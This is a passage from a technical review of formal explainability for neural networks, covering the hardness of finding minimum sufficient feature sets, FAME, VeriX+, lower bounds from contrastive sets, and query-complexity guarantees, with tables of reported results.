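De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested a larger convolutional network, with seven layers, 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters. Ordinary deletion took more than seven hours per image on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. On a smaller network with 24,600 units, it took 45 minutes per MNIST image and returned 248 pixels on average. The sets it returned are sufficient, but the verifier found no flips in any of these runs, so every feature was kept because its query timed out.

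De Palma and colleagues therefore propose reporting a feature as unknown when its query times out and letting it vary in later queries. Flips are easier to find when more features are free, so fewer queries time out. On the smaller network, the time per MNIST image fell from 45 to 10 minutes. The returned sets grew to 255 pixels, of which 160 had a flip and 95 were unknown. However, some flips rely on changes to unknown features, so a flip does not prove that the feature is necessary in the full returned set. It proves only that the 160 pixels would not be sufficient if any one of them were missing.

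FAME replaces most of the individual queries with a bound that covers many features at once. For each other class, it computes a linear function of the input that is never below that class's lead over the original class. As long as this function stays at or below zero for every other class, the decision cannot change. Each free feature adds at most a known amount to the function, so FAME can free any group of features whose amounts add up to no more than the available margin. For example, with a margin of 1.0 and amounts of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, it can free the first three together.

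With two classes, this is the same sorting problem as for perceptrons, and taking the smallest amounts first frees as many features as possible. With more classes, the freed features must fit within several margins at once. Freeing as many as possible is then NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. On a fully connected MNIST network, the greedy rule left 448 features held after one round, and an exact solver left 441. Repeating the greedy rule with tighter bounds reduced this to 225. The exact solver's answer was optimal only for the linear bounds it was given, and was almost twice as large as a set that FAME could prove sufficient.

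Boumazouza and colleagues also computed provable sets for ResNet-2B, a residual network that classifies CIFAR-10 images, and believe they are the first to do so for such a complex architecture. These networks all classify images of at most 32 × 32 pixels, and the sets are sufficient only for small changes to those pixels. The ImageNet explanations from SST have no proof of sufficiency.

### Small sets and large sets

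A verified set gives an upper bound on the minimum, even if the method that found the set has no guarantee. If a verifier confirms that a set of 11 features is sufficient, the minimum is at most 11. One more query can check whether the empty set is sufficient. If it is not, the minimum is at least 1, so the 11-feature set is within a factor of 11 of the minimum.

A large set proves much less about the minimum size. When deletion returns 784 features, the minimum may be 784 or 1, because subset-minimality does not distinguish these cases. Proving that the minimum is large requires a lower bound for that particular input, which rules out every smaller set.

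A set may be large only because the method ran out of time. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues stopped ordinary deletion and a faster method after 100 seconds on MNIST, 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on GTSRB. Ordinary deletion had 409, 449 and 502 pixels left on average, and the faster method had 204, 308 and 231. Both methods would have reached the same sets with enough time, so the difference came entirely from the speed of verification.

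Even runs that finish can overstate the minimum. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which improves the order of the features and tests groups of them together. Boumazouza and colleagues compared VeriX+ alone with a version that starts from FAME's result. Both aim at subset-minimal sets, but their average sizes differ:

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
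|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 14 s | 224 features, 14 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 57 s | 114 features, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56 s | 333 features, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185 s | 322 features, 138 s |

On the convolutional MNIST network, the average minimum is at most 114, so the VeriX+ sets are at least 40 percent too large on average. By the same argument, FAME's sets for the fully connected GTSRB network are at least 6 percent too large, despite the FAME paper's claim of consistently smaller explanations. These percentages are lower limits, and both methods would produce the same explanation sizes even if the true minimum were 10 features.

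### What the theorems imply for explainers

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time explainer sometimes returns a set that is not sufficient or is far larger than the minimum. These failures occur on infinitely many inputs, because a table of correct answers could fix any finite number of them.

This conclusion does not apply to deletion, because its verifier can take exponential time. But deletion makes only one call per feature. Even with a perfect verifier, polynomially many calls cannot guarantee a set near the minimum size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Better verifiers will therefore make deletion faster and reduce timeouts, but they will not give it a good approximation factor.

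Anchors uses random samples, and other explainers could use random orders or random restarts. The theorems cover these randomised methods only if we assume that BPP does not contain NP. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, and the two are equivalent if BPP = P.

The padded network with 410 features from the proof for baseline-sufficient sets shows why randomness does not help. Its smallest sufficient set has at most 10 features if the formula is satisfiable and 400 if it is not. Suppose a randomised explainer finds a set within a factor of √410 of the minimum in at least 1 percent of its runs. We run it 500 times and check each result with one run of the network. If the formula is satisfiable, the chance that no run produces a sufficient set of at most 202 features is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. If it is unsatisfiable, no such set exists. The procedure would therefore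 decide satisfiability with high probability, and the same argument works for formulas of any size. Unless BPP contains NP, every polynomial-time randomised explainer has inputs on which it comes this close to the minimum in fewer than 1 percent of its runs.

These results do not establish how often hard cases occur in practice. The proofs rely on networks built to encode logical formulas, and networks trained on images or text may rarely resemble them. The measurements do not establish this either, because they compare explainers with one another and the true minimum is unknown.

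If Wäldchen and colleagues' conjecture about the sampling distributions of Anchors is correct, no version of the method can guarantee a set near the minimum size in polynomial time for those distributions, unless P = NP. Anchors has no such guarantee, so the theorem would not contradict the method, but it would limit what users can infer from a large set.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that the theorems do not directly apply to the running time of heuristics in practice, but that Anchors and SIS still scale poorly and often depend on strong assumptions. Both may group the input into far fewer features, and SIS may focus on inputs that the network classifies with very high confidence. In their IMDB experiment, Anchors did not finish within ten minutes for 20 percent of the reviews.

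In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) suggest accepting an explanation that is good enough to be useful instead of searching for the best one. Their theorems concern counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would alter the decision. They show that, for a common way of scoring these explanations, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best one even within an exponentially large factor for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, unless P = NP. They add that heuristics still often produce useful explanations, and they call for more research on average cases.

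They also recognise that some applications may need the best explanation, and conclude that some types of classifier are then unacceptable. For sufficient sets, this would favour perceptrons and, where a logarithmic factor is acceptable, single decision trees.

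## Bounds for one input and guarantees on average

The inapproximability theorems concern algorithms that must succeed for every network and every input. They do not rule out proving that a particular set is close to the minimum for one input, or designing an algorithm that finds small sets for most inputs. A proof about one input needs both a verified set and a lower bound on the minimum, which comes from changes to the input that flip the decision.

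### Lower bounds from contrastive sets

A contrastive set is a set of features whose change alone can flip the decision. For any classifier, as for decision trees, a set S of features is worst-case sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. If S contains no feature from some contrastive set, changing that set can flip the decision while S stays fixed, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some completion flips the decision, and the features it changes form a contrastive set outside S.

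Disjoint contrastive sets give a lower bound because a sufficient set must contain a different feature from each of them. Suppose a verifier confirms that a set of 20 features is sufficient, and we find 12 disjoint contrastive sets. The minimum size is then between 12 and 20, so the verified set is at most 20/12, or about 1.67, times the minimum size for this input. We need a verifier for the upper bound, but we can check the lower bound by running the network 12 times, once on each changed input.

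Overlapping contrastive sets can give a stronger lower bound than disjoint ones. If the pairs {1,2}, {2,3} and {1,3} are all contrastive, counting disjoint sets gives a bound of only 1, because every two pairs overlap. But no single feature is in all three pairs, so a sufficient set needs at least 2 features. The size of a minimum hitting set for any collection of contrastive sets is a lower bound, and it equals the size of the minimum sufficient set when the collection includes every contrastive set. Exact solvers repeatedly compute a minimum hitting set for the contrastive sets found so far, use a verifier to check whether it is sufficient, and add a new contrastive set if it is not. If a solver runs out of time, the size of the last minimum hitting set it computed is still a valid lower bound.

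### A method that computes both bounds

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, used this duality, which they credit to Alexey Ignatiev and others, to bound the minimum for neural networks. They presented the method at the TACAS conference in 2023 and describe it as the first to produce verified explanations that provably approximate the minimum. It runs two processes in parallel. One is deletion with a verifier, where the number of features still held is the upper bound. The other computes the lower bound:

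1. It frees each feature alone and asks the verifier whether the decision can flip. If it can, that feature belongs to every sufficient set.
2. It frees each pair of the remaining features. If the decision can flip, every sufficient set contains at least one of the two.
3. It adds the number of single features from step 1 to the size of a minimum vertex cover of the pairs, which is the smallest set of features that meets every pair.

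A 784-pixel image requires 784 queries for single pixels and up to 306,936 for pairs. Each query is fairly easy because almost all features are fixed.

The contrastive sets also speed up deletion, which can keep any feature that forms a contrastive set on its own without testing it. Once deletion frees one feature of a contrastive pair, it has to keep the other. Bassan and Katz also free features in groups by binary search, and use each completion that flips the decision to find more features that must stay. On MNIST, their method settled 40.4 percent more features within an hour than ordinary deletion, and its sets were 9.7 percent smaller.

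Both networks were small, with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 30 and 10 units. One classified MNIST digits with 96.6 percent accuracy, and the other clothing (Fashion-MNIST) with 87.6 percent. For each network, Bassan and Katz explained the 100 images with the smallest margin between the two highest scores, allowing one hour per image. They also tried explanations made of whole patches of neighbouring pixels.

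| Dataset | Explanation made of | Finished within an hour | Average time | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | pixels | 16% | 54 min | 1.61 |
| MNIST | patches | 100% | 115 s | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 100% | 141 s | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST | patches | 100% | 120 s | 1.62 |

Each factor is the number of pixels in the returned set divided by the lower bound on the minimum number of pixels. (The paper's text gives 1.19 instead of 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST.) Patches are much faster on MNIST, but the proven factor is worse, because a patch can add many pixels to the explanation while a contrastive patch proves only that an explanation needs at least one of its pixels. Relative to the smallest explanation made of patches, the factors are 1.49 and 1.15.

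The choice of images probably makes these factors better than they would be for typical inputs. When two scores are almost equal, changing a single pixel is more likely to flip the decision, which raises the lower bound. On an ordinary image, the network may be so confident that there are few contrastive sets of one or two pixels.

Bassan and Katz computed the vertex cover with the greedy 2-approximation, which takes both features of each uncovered pair, so only half the size of its result is a valid lower bound. They do not say whether they halved it. For example, the function (x1 AND x2) OR NOT x3 at the input (1,1,0) has the contrastive pairs {1,3} and {2,3}, and the greedy algorithm may return {1,3}. Without halving, the lower bound would be 2, and the sufficient set {1,2} would appear to be minimum, although {3} is sufficient. If they did not halve the reported bounds, the correct factors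 could be up to twice as large, or up to 3.22 for MNIST.

The paper's appendix extends the lower bound to larger contrastive sets by finding a minimum hitting set for each size of contrastive set and adding up the sizes of these hitting sets. This sum can be too large to be a valid lower bound. For the contrastive sets {1,2} and {1,3,4}, it is 1 + 1 = 2, although feature 1 alone hits both. A valid bound has to use one minimum hitting set for the contrastive sets of all sizes together. The experiments used only contrastive sets of one or two features, for which the sum is correct because the pairs contain none of the single features.

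Later work has mostly made the verified sets faster to compute. Bassan's *Formal XAI* reviews several of these methods, including one that merges similar neurons, and an extension to systems in which a network acts over several steps. None of the methods it reviews provides a new lower bound. According to the review, the largest networks that verifiers can handle grew from fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 to about 10 million in 2023–2025, which is still too small for state-of-the-art models. Faster verifiers should also help with lower bounds, but many of the newer methods allow each pixel to change only slightly. Contrastive sets must respect the same limit, so small ones are likely to be rarer.

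### How loose the lower bound can be

Small contrastive sets guarantee a fairly tight bound on the minimum size of a sufficient set. Suppose we collect disjoint contrastive sets until every contrastive set overlaps at least one of them, which one verifier call can confirm. The union of the collected sets is then a sufficient set. If we have m sets of at most d features each, the minimum size is between m and dm. For example, 12 sets of at most three features give a sufficient set of at most 36 features, which is at most 3 times the minimum size.

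The bound can be very loose if every contrastive set is large. Consider a perceptron with 784 binary features that outputs 1 if at least 393 of them are 1. At the all-ones input, a minimum sufficient set has 393 features. Flipping the decision requires changing at least 392 features, half of the total, so there are at most two disjoint contrastive sets. The lower bound on the minimum size is therefore only 2, and even for a minimum set the proven factor would be 393/2, or 196.5.

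Overlapping contrastive sets help little with this perceptron. Every contrastive set contains at least half of the features, so in any collection of them, some feature belongs to at least half of the sets. Holding that feature leaves at most half of the sets still to be hit, and each further step halves the remainder again or better. A million contrastive sets therefore have a hitting set of at most 20 features, so they cannot give a lower bound above 20. Sorting the features by weight immediately gives a perceptron's exact minimum, so the difficulty comes entirely from this type of proof.

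Finding even one contrastive set can also be hard, since it can require finding a satisfying assignment. The lower bound does not require the smallest contrastive sets, so any sets a heuristic search finds give a valid bound, but the search may find none.

### Approximating the smallest change

The smallest contrastive set is also an explanation, because it is the smallest set of features that someone would have to change to get a different decision. Artelt and colleagues credit Lily Weng and others (2018) with the main earlier result on approximating such changes. Weng and others showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for ReLU networks with n neurons can find an input with a different output whose distance from the original is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the smallest possible. Distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, which for binary features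 is the number of features changed.

The padding used for baseline-sufficient sets gives a much larger factor for binary features, even when we already know one change that works. Take the function

f = Φ(u₁, …, u_d) OR (v₁ AND … AND v_M)

at the all-zeros input, and suppose that Φ is false there. Changing all M padding features to 1 always flips the decision. If Φ is satisfiable, at most d changes are enough, and otherwise at least M are necessary. Choosing M as before rules out every factor n^(1−ε), where n is the number of features, unless P = NP. This is a consequence of the construction and not a published theorem about smallest changes.

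The exponentially large factor that Artelt and colleagues rule out applies to a different objective. Instead of requiring the decision to flip, it adds a penalty for missing the desired output to the cost of the change:

(output − desired output)² + λ · cost of the change.

The factor is 2^p(n) for any polynomial p, where n is the number of nodes in the network. Artelt and colleagues prove the same for sums of decision trees and for nearest-neighbour models.

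The proof turns a formula with three literals per clause into a network that outputs 0 for a satisfying assignment and at least M for anything else. Each clause has a hidden unit that outputs M if the clause is false, and each variable has one that outputs M if the input sets both the variable and its negation to 1. The desired output is 0 and λ is 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the objective can be as low as the penalty for changing some features; otherwise, it is at least M².

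With ten variables, the network has 20 inputs, so the cost, measured as the number of changed features, is at most 20. Ruling out a factor of 2^100 requires M² to exceed 20 · 2^100, so M must exceed about 5 × 10^15. That number has only 16 digits, so it can be written as a weight in the network. Larger factors need longer weights, but the number of digits stays polynomial for every p.

No such factor is possible for the size of a sufficient set, because returning all features is always within a factor of the minimum equal to the number of features. The penalized objective has no comparable limit, because its value depends on the weights and can be exponentially large. The factor 2^p(n) therefore reflects the scale of the output more than the size of the change. If the penalty were 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the objective would be 1 when nothing is changed and at least λ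 for any successful change of at least one feature. Changing nothing would then be within a factor of 1/λ of the minimum when λ is at most 1.

### Small sets for most inputs

*Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) gives an algorithm with a guarantee for most inputs of any classifier with binary features. The algorithm uses the classifier only by running it on inputs. Let C be the minimum size of a worst-case sufficient set, averaged over all inputs. For a uniformly random input, with probability at least 1 − γ, the algorithm returns a (1 − ε)-sufficient set whose size is polynomial in C, 1/ε and 1/γ. Its running time is polynomial in these quantities and the number of features n.

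The algorithm follows one path through a decision tree that approximates the classifier, and the features tested on that path form the explanation. A tree of depth 50 can have about 10^15 leaves, but the algorithm builds only the path for the given input, which has 50 tests. Clifford Smyth proved that a shallow tree can closely approximate a function with a small C. If the tree agrees with the classifier on almost all inputs, most of its paths are (1 − ε)-sufficient.

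At each step, the algorithm holds the feature that most reduces the classifier's noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each free feature takes a new random value with some small probability p. This avoids the problem Anchors has with the earlier function of 108 features. For x1 XOR x2, with p = 0.1, holding one feature lowers the noise sensitivity from 0.095 to 0.05, even though it does not make the decision more secure. Holding an irrelevant feature does not change the noise sensitivity, so the algorithm would choose x1 and x2 before the votes and switches.

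Combining the bounds in the proof gives a polynomial of order C⁶/(εγ)³⁰ for the size in the guarantee. When ε and γ are both 0.1, this is 10⁶⁰ · C⁶, more than the number of features in any real input. The theorem shows that the size need not grow with n, but it gives no useful limit for a particular network.

The guarantee is also limited to the uniform distribution. Almost no random black-and-white images of 784 pixels look like a digit, so the algorithm could fail on every recognisable digit and still satisfy its guarantee. Blanc and colleagues believe the restriction to uniform binary inputs is unnecessary, and attribute it to the analysis of the tree-learning method they use. Smyth's theorem itself holds for any distribution with independent features.

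### Why the hardness proofs do not apply

Blanc and colleagues' result does not contradict the theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues because it allows failures on some inputs and compares the size with an average over all inputs. The ten-variable instance from that theorem's proof, with 70 block bits and 10,002 padding bits, illustrates how much these differences matter. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the smallest 0.9-sufficient set at the all-ones input has 10,002 features.

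The all-ones input is one of 2^10,072 inputs. A random input almost never has all padding bits equal to 1, so this function outputs 0 on almost every input. Holding a single padding bit at 0 guarantees that output for every completion, so C is about 1. If the formula is satisfiable but false when all its variables are 0, the output is 1 only if some block or the padding is all ones. At least 92 percent of inputs therefore still have output 0, and the empty set is 0.92-sufficient for them. An algorithm that always returns the empty set would satisfy the guarantee for ε = γ = 0.1 in both cases without revealing whether the formula is satisfiable.

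The algorithm computes a separate set of features for each input, rather than a global explanation like those of Bassan and colleagues, so its sets can be small even when the classifier's output depends on different features for different inputs.

### Queries to monotone functions

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *The Query Complexity of Certification*, removed both the exceptional inputs and the error in sufficiency, but only for monotone functions. Suppose every input has a worst-case sufficient set of at most k features. Given any input, their algorithm runs the function O(k⁸ log n) times and, with high probability, returns such a set. The algorithm assumes no distribution over inputs.

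A classic algorithm by Dana Angluin achieves the same size with n runs, by deletion. Blanc and colleagues show that this is essentially optimal for local search, where each new run changes one feature of an input already tried, even if k is 1. Their own algorithm also evaluates inputs far from the given one:

1. It estimates the critical probability, at which random inputs whose features are 1 with that probability give output 1 half of the time.
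2. It fixes the feature with the most influence on the output at that probability. If the critical probability is at least ½, it fixes the feature at 0, and otherwise at 1.
3. It repeats this until the function is constant. Each step moves the critical probability towards 0 or 1 by at least order 1/k³, so about k³ steps are enough.

The fixed features form a sufficient set for some input, but not necessarily for the given one. Repeating the procedure about k times produces a sufficient set for the given input, because every sufficient set for output 1 shares a feature with every sufficient set for output 0. Deletion then reduces this set to at most k features.

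At least order k log n runs are necessary, even if the algorithm may return a set much larger than k. The growth with n is therefore the best possible, but the factor k⁸ makes the number of runs large. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the algorithm needs fewer runs than deletion only above about 3,000 features for k = 2 and about nine million for k = 5.

Here, too, k is not the minimum for the given input. For the earlier function z OR (y₁ AND … AND y₇₈₄), deletion may return all 784 y features instead of {z}. This does not exceed k, because the minimum is 784 at the input where z is 0 and every y is 1. In general, deletion on a monotone function always returns at most k features. If it returns a set S for output 1, then changing any feature of S flips the output at the input with ones exactly on S. Every sufficient set for that input must therefore contain S, so k is at least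 the size of S. The guarantee is compatible with Marx's theorem, which rules out approximation relative to the minimum for the given input.

| Guarantee | Inputs covered | Type of sufficiency | Size compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bassan and Katz | the input examined | worst-case | the minimum for that input |
| Blanc and colleagues (2021) | most uniformly random inputs | (1 − ε)-sufficient | a polynomial in the average minimum |
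| Blanc and colleagues (2022) | every input of a monotone function | worst-case | the largest minimum of any input |

Without monotonicity, the number of runs grows exponentially in k. Blanc and colleagues give an upper bound of order 2^k · k log n and a lower bound of order 2^k + k log n. For example, if a function outputs 1 only for one hidden setting of k features, each random run finds that setting with probability 2^(−k). For k = 50, this takes about 10^15 runs on average. The lower bound holds even if P = NP, but it applies only to explainers that treat the network as a black box. A verifier reads the weights, so it may find the hidden setting much sooner.
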